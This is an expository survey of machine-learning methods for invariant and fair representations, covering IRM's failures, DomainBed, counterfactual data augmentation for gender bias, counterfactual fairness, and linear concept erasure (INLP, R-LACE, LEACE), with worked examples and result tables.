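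This proves that IRM's objective doesn't distinguish such an encoder from a good one, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would produce one, since the network would have to learn where the training data end. The argument matters mainly because it removes the guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend it to several of IRM's successors, including one that penalises differences between the environments' losses.

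### Errors that cancel

IRMv1 has a further weakness, which unlimited data and environments don't always cure. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and code the bits and the label as +1 or −1. In their counterexample, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% in testing. They calculate the squared-error losses exactly:

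| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the true constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, because its penalty depends on only one average per environment, while invariance requires the right prediction for every value of Z. When both bits are +1, IRMv1 predicts 0.96, but the label's true average is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel exactly in each environment. Rescaling all the predictions therefore wouldn't reduce the loss, so the penalty is zero. Adding any number of environments in which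 colour disagrees less than 28% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

Here the damage affects only confidence, since all three trained predictors pick the label that matches the shape and would be right 90% of the time. The damage was also milder with real networks. On coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 looked worse mainly when the network processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM.

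Sampling error makes the exact constraint unusable. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. With an unlimited penalty weight λ, the only remaining solution was to predict 0 for every input. A smaller λ avoids this, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

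### The comparison with ordinary training

The choice of λ and other settings matters a great deal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test bed with nine algorithms and seven image datasets, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They hid one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. They picked settings in three ways, including one that used labelled data from the hidden domain, which a real developer wouldn't have.

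| Algorithm | Average, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, same settings | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point, however the settings were chosen. ERM also outperformed earlier published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

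IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when settings had to be chosen using data from the training domains. Colour predicts the label well in those domains, so choosing the most accurate model means choosing one that uses colour. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original experiment used test-environment accuracy to choose IRM's settings.

DomainBed is weak evidence against IRM under the shifts IRM was designed for, because Colored MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes. In the others, the images may change from photographs to cartoons, for example, but a picture of a dog is still labeled a dog, so ERM has no obvious reason to fail. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this distinction and ask, "Are these the right datasets?" Arjovsky and colleagues had also expected ERM to do well when people label images in the same way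 everywhere. DomainBed is better evidence that IRM can reduce accuracy when those shifts are absent. Even with settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM over the other six datasets.

Datasets built around misleading correlations haven't settled which methods work best, because the rankings differ between datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares how methods rank on several of them. Methods that do well on Waterbirds, where most water birds appear in front of water, tend to do badly on another dataset, NICO++.

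Recent studies mostly agree with DomainBed that IRM doesn't outperform ERM, but leave open whether other methods do. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives on motion-sensor data in two set-ups. None was significantly better than ERM overall in either set-up, and several were significantly worse in one. The best alternative, an improved recipe for ordinary training called ERM++, gained 0.8 points, which wasn't significant. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and up to 86.4% for newer methods. But ERM had already reached 85.7% in DomainBed, so the newer methods' lead is smaller than it looks.

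Pretraining has made a bigger difference than any of these objectives. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained with plain ERM on the pooled domains, using features from a large CLIP model, averages 98.6% on PACS. The paper's own method gives the predictor a description of the domain instead of hiding it. This helped in most configurations, but with that CLIP model the average stayed at 98.6%. Scores this close to the ceiling leave little room to compare methods for learning invariance on PACS.

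### Groups as environments

Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest applying invariant prediction to fairness by treating demographic groups as environments, so that the best way to treat people with the same relevant features does not depend on their group. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, equate IRM's constraint with group sufficiency, a fairness criterion closely tied to calibration by group.

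This requirement differs from parity and equalized odds. In the exam example, a firm that hires everyone who took the course hires 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Of the people who will pass, it hires 94% in A and 63% in B. But 75% of its hires pass in each group, so taking the course predicts the same chance of passing in both.

Fairness researchers often lack group labels, and robustness researchers often lack environment labels. Creager and colleagues infer them from the errors of an ordinary model:

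1. Train a reference model with ERM.
2. Keep it fixed, and divide the training examples into two environments so that the model violates IRM's constraint as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM, or with another method that uses environment labels, on the inferred environments.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour. The useful split puts images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. This is a much sharper contrast than in the original environments, where colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images. The new model reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, though the difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

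Creager and colleagues also altered the Adult dataset so that race and sex helped predict income in training, but their correlations with income were reversed in testing. ERM's accuracy fell to 31.1%. A method that gives more weight to badly predicted examples reached 61.3%, and environment inference reached 78.8% with better calibration, without using group labels. On Waterbirds, environment inference raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while a method given the true group labels reached 84.6%. Creager and colleagues call their results optimistic because they chose settings partly using validation data that real users may not have.

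Environment inference works only if the reference model has learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST, shape predicted the training labels better than color did. The reference model, trained with ERM, then learned shape and did well in testing, but environment inference led the new model to discard shape, and the new model failed.

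## Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data, whereas adversaries, kernels and invariance penalties act on the encoder or the loss. For each example, the developer adds a copy with a different value of the attribute S but the same label, then trains an ordinary model on both. S no longer predicts the label in the enlarged dataset, so using it does not improve the model's predictions there.

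Suppose the data in the exam example include a group column. If the developer adds a copy of each person's record with the group switched, both groups contain the same mix of people, and the model predicts 77% for everyone with X = 1. Deleting the column would have the same effect. Either way, a firm that hires everyone with X = 1 still has a parity gap of 18 points. Augmentation is more useful for text, which has no group column to delete.

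### Swapping words

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, add copies of sentences to the corpus with the gendered words swapped, using a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". "The doctor ran because he is late" gets a copy with "she". One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. The pronoun refers to the doctor in both versions, so the label stays the same. If a corpus has nine such sentences with "he" and one with "she", the augmented corpus has ten of each.

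"Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car", so the program checks each word's part of speech. It also leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, to avoid phrases like "King Elizabeth".

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues put occupations into template sentences and compared the model's scores for "he" and "she". In one coreference model, the average difference fell from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy (F1) rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. In another, the difference fell by 68% and F1 by 0.1 points. In a small language model, swapping with the grammatical rules reduced bias by 46%, and swapping without them reduced it by 85%. Swapping without the rules has an advantage in this test, which uses the same swaps. A smaller difference shows only that the model has learned to ignore these words in these sentences, not that it is free of gender bias.

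The exception for named people can make bias worse. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text about Tom that says he is a successful and powerful executive. The program leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom, so the augmented corpus links "he" with "executive" twice. Anonymising the names in the training data would avoid this, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real texts contain names, so the associations return when the model is used.

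Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap names. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Strength matters because swapping John for Taylor, a name common among both men and women, would often fail to change the gender. Frequency matters because if James became Sybil, a much rarer name, Sybil would appear mostly in contexts typical of men and become a new marker of them.

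They also replaced copying with substitution. Each document has a 50% chance of having all its listed words swapped, and is otherwise left unchanged. This keeps the corpus the same size and avoids odd statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times.

They tested the methods on word embeddings (vectors that represent the meanings of words) trained on news articles and on Wikipedia. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with either gender in the original embeddings and measured how cleanly these words still separated into two clusters. With both changes, cluster purity fell by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia. No method without name swaps reduced purity nearly as much. A longer word list doesn't explain the result, since giving the same names to another method, which removes a gender direction from the vectors, reduced purity by only 11% on news and 1% on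 Wikipedia.

Any fixed list of gendered word pairs has gaps. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that pairing "manager" with "manageress" may reinforce the idea that managers are men, that words like "breastfeed" have no natural counterpart, and that pairs leave out non-binary people.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun can require changes throughout the sentence. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with four of the six words changed. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automate this in four steps:

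1. Analyse the grammar of the sentence.
2. Change the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Use a statistical model to infer which other words must change. It scores how well grammatically linked words agree, and favours leaving words as they are.
4. Use a second model to write the new forms.

They compared the output with sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Excluding the noun itself, about 90% of words had the right form in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. In phrases like "an engineer and a writer", the method may change only the first noun because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

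They then trained language models on Wikipedia sentences in four languages and compared the log-probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Augmentation shrank the average gap by a factor of 2.5, with factors for individual languages ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. If the logarithms are natural, the masculine version of "the good engineer" in Spanish was about 41 times as likely as the feminine one before augmentation and 7 times as likely afterwards. When they swapped only the nouns, the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct masculine phrase.

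Zmigrod and colleagues' detailed results on grammaticality were generally good, but they varied between languages, and Hebrew was an exception. These results are more mixed than the claim in their abstract that the method doesn't sacrifice grammaticality, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats.

### Editing the label instead of the attribute

Swapping works only for attributes the developer has thought of. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, instead asked people to edit texts so that the label changed. If an editor turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one but keeps the word "horror", the word appears once with each label and no longer predicts sentiment, even if nobody suspected it was a shortcut.

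Each of 2,500 sampled film reviews went to two workers, who had to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, including a second task, cost $10,778.

The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews for a support vector machine (SVM) that uses word frequencies and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

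| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Training the SVM on more ordinary reviews did little to improve its accuracy on the revised ones. Adding revised reviews instead helped a great deal, and the SVM's accuracy on the originals was less than two points lower than when it was trained on the same number of ordinary reviews.

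The same editing process produced the revised training and test reviews, so results on other data are more informative. Training BERT on the combined data instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

The second task was natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Here, too, training on revisions greatly improved accuracy on revised examples. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, on other datasets, training with revisions had no advantage over training on a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes gave lower accuracy on difficult examples. The paper concludes that if an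 edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious value in paying for edits as training data, although they remain useful for testing.

### When the edits are too narrow

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes these mixed results to the limited variety of the edits. When editors leave a feature unchanged, it stops predicting the label, whether it is a shortcut or a genuine clue.

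The preparatory course in the exam example shows how this happens. 75% of those who took it pass, compared with 15% of the others. If the mock exam is equally accurate for both groups, the best predictor that uses the course and the mock result has an error rate of 17.5%. Suppose editors add a copy of every record, reversing the outcome and the mock result but leaving the course unchanged. In the combined data, half of those who took the course pass, and so do half of those who didn't. A model trained on this data learns to ignore the course, and its error rate on real candidates rises to 20%.

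Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model. The model learns to use exactly the genuine clues if editors change all of them, but augmentation can be worse than none if editors change only some. In the special case they analyse, Joshi and He say augmentation hurts when the edited clues carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal. Working through their formulas gives a threshold of 50% instead, but editing only some of the clues can do harm under either threshold.

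They also trained RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, on inference examples with one kind of edit at a time. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on edits that inserted words raised its accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered its accuracy on edits that changed a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Using more kinds of edit with the same number of examples improved accuracy on a separate dataset.

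Editing can also strengthen an existing shortcut. People often make a sentence contradict another by adding "not", so the revised data linked negation with contradiction more strongly than the original. On examples where the hypothesis contained a negation but didn't contradict the premise, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The gains may be smaller for better models. On the separate dataset, training on edits instead of the same amount of ordinary data raised BERT's accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, by 3.8 points.

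Language models can write more varied edits than hurried workers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a model to write looser counterfactuals, which could differ more from the original reviews. Training on these improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. Work on gender bias has also moved beyond fixed lists to learned generators and methods that take context into account, such as *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

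Edits are harder to trust when the generator has more freedom. A generator that has learned stereotypes could turn a male surgeon into a female nurse, which would reinforce the association the developer wants to remove. It could also fail to change a review's sentiment, leaving the edited copy with the wrong label. Joshi and He suggest that models write the edits and people label them. The labelers would catch wrong labels but might miss unintended changes to other features.

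### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping a word leaves the rest of the text as it was, but a person's group can affect many other things about them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) takes these effects into account. It requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution as it would have had if they had belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ_A = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_B = y | X = x, S = s)

for every y, x and s. Here Ŷ_A is the prediction the person would get as a member of group A. Calculating it requires a causal model of how the group affects the features, and takes three steps:

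1. Infer the person's unobserved background factors from their data.
2. Set the group to A.
3. Recompute every feature that depends on the group, and then the prediction.

Suppose people in group A are more likely to take the preparatory course because their schools advertise it more, and a firm hires everyone who took it. Switching the group column changes none of the firm's decisions, since the firm doesn't use that column. But many people in group B who didn't take the course would have taken it had they been in A, so the rule isn't counterfactually fair. The data alone don't determine how many. If 75% of A and 25% of B took the course, the share of people in B who didn't take it but would have in A could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on the causal model.

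Researchers disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) cites an earlier paper that describes them in its title as "basically" the same. A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair to individuals. If a firm hires the half of group A with some inborn trait and the half of group B without it, the hiring rates are equal, yet everyone would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

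It may also not make sense to change only a person's race or sex. We can change the name on a résumé to test how an employer reacts to the name, but a person's race or sex can affect their schooling, their work and how others treat them from birth. If we hold all of this fixed, we compare the person with someone who may be very unusual in the other group, but if we let it change, we have to decide how much can differ before we are describing someone else.

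One answer is to define S as what the employer perceives when the application arrives. This makes the change much clearer, but it leaves out any unfairness that affected the application earlier. *Counterfactual Fairness* instead models those earlier causes explicitly, on the grounds that independence criteria can't show how unfairness arises. Two analysts can still disagree about the causal model, and therefore about whether the same decision is fair.

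### How causal direction determines the right invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to any attribute S that shouldn't affect a prediction. Let X(s) be the text as it would have been if S had been s and everything else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, for all s and s′, f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) with probability 1. When S is a protected attribute such as sex, the paper treats this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

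Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written text, so we can't confirm this property from ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues instead work out which statistical independence an invariant predictor must satisfy, which depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. An invariant predictor can use only X*, the part of the text that S doesn't affect.

- **The label causes the text.** A viewer's opinion of a film determines both the star rating and what the review says, and S is the film's genre. Genre and rating may be correlated, perhaps because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings. X* is then related to genre only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, the prediction must be independent of genre, which is the class-conditional condition.
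- **The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and S is the review's sentiment. Suppose sentiment and votes share a cause, such as the type of product. X* affects the votes but is unrelated to sentiment, so the prediction must be independent of sentiment overall, which is the marginal condition. Conditioning on the votes could create a correlation: if a badly written review gets many votes, the product type is a likely explanation, and product type is related to sentiment.

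Which condition applies also depends on how the data were collected. If the text causes the label but the label's correlation with S arises only from how examples were selected, the class-conditional condition applies, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

The mock exam result fits the first case if group membership affects it only through its correlation with the final outcome. A predictor that uses X can then be counterfactually invariant despite its parity gap, and equalizing the rates would not make it more invariant.

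Veitch and colleagues add an MMD penalty to encourage whichever independence the causal structure implies. They warn that the wrong penalty may fail to produce invariance or may remove too much information. Even the right penalty guarantees only a necessary condition for invariance, since groups can have the same distribution of predictions while individual predictions still change with S. They also prove that, when the label causes the text, the best invariant predictor in training remains the best invariant predictor in a new environment if only the non-causal link between S and Y changes and the base rate stays the same. When the text causes the label, this result needs further assumptions.

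For fairness, the theorem gives a basis for choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds, though Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that basis is ethically sound. The choice also requires knowing the causal direction, which may not be possible to determine from the data alone.

### Relying on an attribute and encoding it

Augmentation and counterfactual invariance both concern how a predictor uses S. The methods in earlier sections are also designed to control what Z contains. Suppose Z = (X, S) and the final predictor gives S a weight of zero. Switching S never changes the prediction, but anyone who receives Z can recover the group exactly. Augmentation trains the predictor not to rely on S, but it doesn't require the encoder to remove S from Z.

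Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings on text altered by name swaps and substitution, then trained a classifier to predict which gender each word had been associated with in the original embeddings. The classifier was still right 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia, although no other method they tested lowered its accuracy further. They don't regard complete removal as the goal, because some associations, such as the one between "engineer" and "car", may have little to do with gender.

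Reducing reliance on S may be enough for a developer who controls the final model, but not for a data owner who releases Z to an untrusted vendor. Parikh and colleagues even suspect that some of the benefits earlier studies attributed to hiding demographic information arose because the methods had failed to remove it.

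## How fair representation learning led to linear concept erasure

The adversaries and penalties in the earlier sections hide S while the encoder is being trained. Concept erasure instead edits the vectors that a trained model produces, so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. This suits language models such as BERT, which most users get already trained. Concept erasure also developed in response to disappointing results with adversarial training on text.

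### An adversary that seemed to fail

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained each encoder on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment, which they inferred from its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweeter's race, gender and age. In the main experiments, each attribute was evenly split within each outcome, so knowing the attribute alone would not help the encoder predict the outcome.

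A recurrent network, the encoder, turned each tweet into Z. The predictor and the adversary were small neural networks, and a gradient reversal layer trained the encoder against the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on the same tweets. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, and random guessing would have given it 50% accuracy.

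| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training adversary's final accuracy was within four percentage points of chance in every case. For sentiment and race, it was 49.0%. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used to train the encoder. Attackers also recovered the attributes from the training tweets, so overfitting doesn't explain the leak.

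Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped in some cases, but none stopped the leak. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, and with ten the network couldn't learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers shouldn't trust the adversary's score and should check it with a separately trained attacker.

They also claim that hiding S in balanced data like theirs guarantees equalized odds as well as parity. The claim about equalized odds is wrong. Suppose Z equals Y in one group and 1 − Y in the other. Z is then 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of S, but the predictor Ŷ = Z is always right for one group and always wrong for the other.

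### Projecting out what a classifier uses

Elazar and Goldberg also worked on the next step. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, propose iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which replaces the contest between two networks with a series of linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each vector z a score w·z + b and guesses the group from its sign. Only the part of z that lies along w affects the score, so removing that part makes the classifier useless. INLP repeats three steps:

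1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from Z.
2. Replace each z by z − (w·z/‖w‖²)w, which removes its component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and continue until it does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The name comes from the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors z for which w·z is zero. All the steps combine into one matrix, which the developer applies to the encoder's output. For a task such as predicting professions, the developer then retrains only the model's last layer.

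Ravfogel and colleagues describe INLP as a combination of two older approaches. It takes the idea of learning from data what to remove from adversarial training, including the work of Xie and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues object that adversarial methods are hard to train and need a main task, which is awkward for pretrained word embeddings. INLP takes the projection from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 removed a "gender subspace" identified from word pairs such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg later showed that much of the bias remained after this removal.

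On the privacy side, they credit nullspace cleaning, a 2017 method by Xu and colleagues that does nearly the opposite. It removes information that a task classifier doesn't use, in case that information is private, but keeps any private information the classifier relies on. The paper cites neither Zemel and colleagues' prototypes nor Edwards and Storkey's adversary. Its link to the first fair encoders is through Elazar and Goldberg, who cite both.

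In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Removing learned directions worked better than removing directions defined by hand-picked word pairs. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten of the hand-defined directions.

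The next test used 393,423 short biographies, with the person's profession as the outcome and gender as the concept. INLP with 300 classifiers roughly halved the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates, from 0.184 to 0.095 (a root mean square over 28 professions). Accuracy at predicting the profession from BERT's representations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, but small changes can add up over hundreds of rounds.

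They also noticed that gender could be hidden in the whole dataset but recoverable among nurses alone. So in the biography test, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. This moves the goal from marginal towards class-conditional invariance, and it means the method needs task labels again.

### The adversarial game with projections

INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Suppose Z has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first has a different average in the two groups. A classifier fitted by least squares uses the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second, which cancels what the two coordinates share and makes the group difference clearer. INLP removes this mixed direction, but 62% of the difference between the groups' averages remains. A second round removes the rest and leaves nothing of Z. Deleting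 only the first coordinate would have removed the whole difference and kept the second.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the best directions by returning to the adversarial game:

min over θ, max over P, of the average loss when θ·Pz predicts S

Here θ is a linear predictor of the concept, and P is a projection that removes k directions. The encoder in the earlier game could be any neural network and also had to predict Y, but this one can only project, and the objective doesn't include Y. For squared error, the solution has a closed form, which removes the direction of the covariance between Z and S. In the example, that direction is the first coordinate.

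Classification has no such formula, and the set of projections isn't convex, because an average of two projections usually isn't a projection. The method, R-LACE, searches over these averages as well, using alternating gradient steps for θ and P. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proposes a broader editing objective that reduces to R-LACE's when limited to a single concept and the same projections.

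On the biographies, R-LACE needed to remove one direction, while INLP needed to remove about 100. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Representation | Linear accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
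| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, then R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned against a neural adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

The adversarially trained model gave a more extreme version of Elazar and Goldberg's result. Its adversary performed close to chance during training, but a new classifier recovered gender almost perfectly. R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely improved fairness in the fine-tuned model, where the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

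Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of face photographs to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses. The projection put something like sunglasses on every face, which shows that a projection can hide a concept by making everyone look as if they have it.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler method that removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. On word embeddings, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

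### A formula for all linear predictors

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages matter so much. It proves that no linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average Z. Convex losses include log loss and squared error. One direction of the proof is short:

1. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average z.
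2. With a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output (Jensen's inequality).
3. If all groups have the same average z, the output in step 2 is the same for every group, so the total loss is at least that of a constant predictor.

Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal for log loss, the averages must be equal, because otherwise a small weight along their difference would lower the loss.

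Many linear maps make the averages equal. The paper's method, also called LEACE (for least-squares concept erasure), is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[z])

W rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P projects onto the directions that covary with S after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, LEACE removes a single direction.

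In the example with two coordinates, an ordinary projection replaces the first coordinate with its average, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which reduces the change to 0.36. Both edits leave the second coordinate unchanged, so the results contain the same information. The smaller change matters because the frozen layers that receive the edited vector were trained on vectors whose two coordinates are correlated.

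On the biographies, LEACE left linear classifiers no better than chance at predicting gender, and it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true-positive gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. A vendor who trains a new classifier could therefore undo much of the fairness gain, even though gender is still linearly hidden. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns averages over all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

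The conflict between hiding S and predicting Y also remains. In the exam example with two mock exams, group A's average is higher by the same amount on both, so INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all remove the sum of the two results and keep their difference. This removes the leak along with everything that helps to predict who passes, as merging "passed both" and "failed both" did earlier. More generally, if the groups' representations differ only because their outcomes do, the direction that separates the groups' averages also separates passes from fails, so linearly erasing S erases all linear information about Y.

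*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that hides the concept from linear predictors while preserving the covariance between Z and the task label. SPLINCE needs task labels, and it can't help in the exam example, where the direction to remove and the direction to preserve are the same.

### The old and new methods compared

| | Adversarial encoders | Linear concept erasure |
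|---|---|---|
| When the change happens | During training | After training, on the finished model's vectors |
| Task labels | Usually needed, unless a decoder replaces the predictor | Not needed by the basic methods |
| Adversaries covered | In theory, every adversary in the class used for training | Linear predictors only |
| Guarantee | Requires an optimal adversary, which training often fails to find | Exact for LEACE on the data used to fit it; INLP relies on new classifiers failing |
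| Limit on damage | A loss for predicting Y or rebuilding X | Few directions removed (R-LACE) or the smallest average change (LEACE) |

The guarantee for linear erasure is stronger because it covers far fewer adversaries. LEACE also estimates the groups' averages from a sample, so a small difference between them can remain in new data. As with the older guarantees, a change in the population can make that difference larger. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise warn that INLP needs enough training data from the same distribution as the test data.

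### What linear probes can miss

Linear erasure can leave a concept fully recoverable. Suppose Z consists of two independent fair bits, as in the earlier example where a linear adversary failed, and S is their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal). The average of Z is (½, ½) for both values of S, so no linear predictor of S beats a constant guess under a convex loss. LEACE therefore leaves Z unchanged, even though Z determines S completely.

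No linear probe trained with a convex loss beats chance on the exclusive-or of two bits, but other linear classifiers can. The rule "guess 1 if at least one bit is 1" separates (0, 0) from the other three points with a straight line and is right in three cases out of four. Training with a convex loss doesn't find this rule because its one mistake adds at least as much loss as its correct guesses remove. *Null It Out* defines a concept as linearly guarded if no linear classifier is more accurate than guessing the larger group. The exclusive-or isn't guarded by that definition, but it is by the one in *LEACE*, which uses convex losses.

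The rule also outputs 1 for everyone with S = 1 and for half of those with S = 0, a parity gap of 50 percentage points. *LEACE* lists parity for every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness, but the equivalence holds only for parity in average scores, not in yes-or-no decisions.

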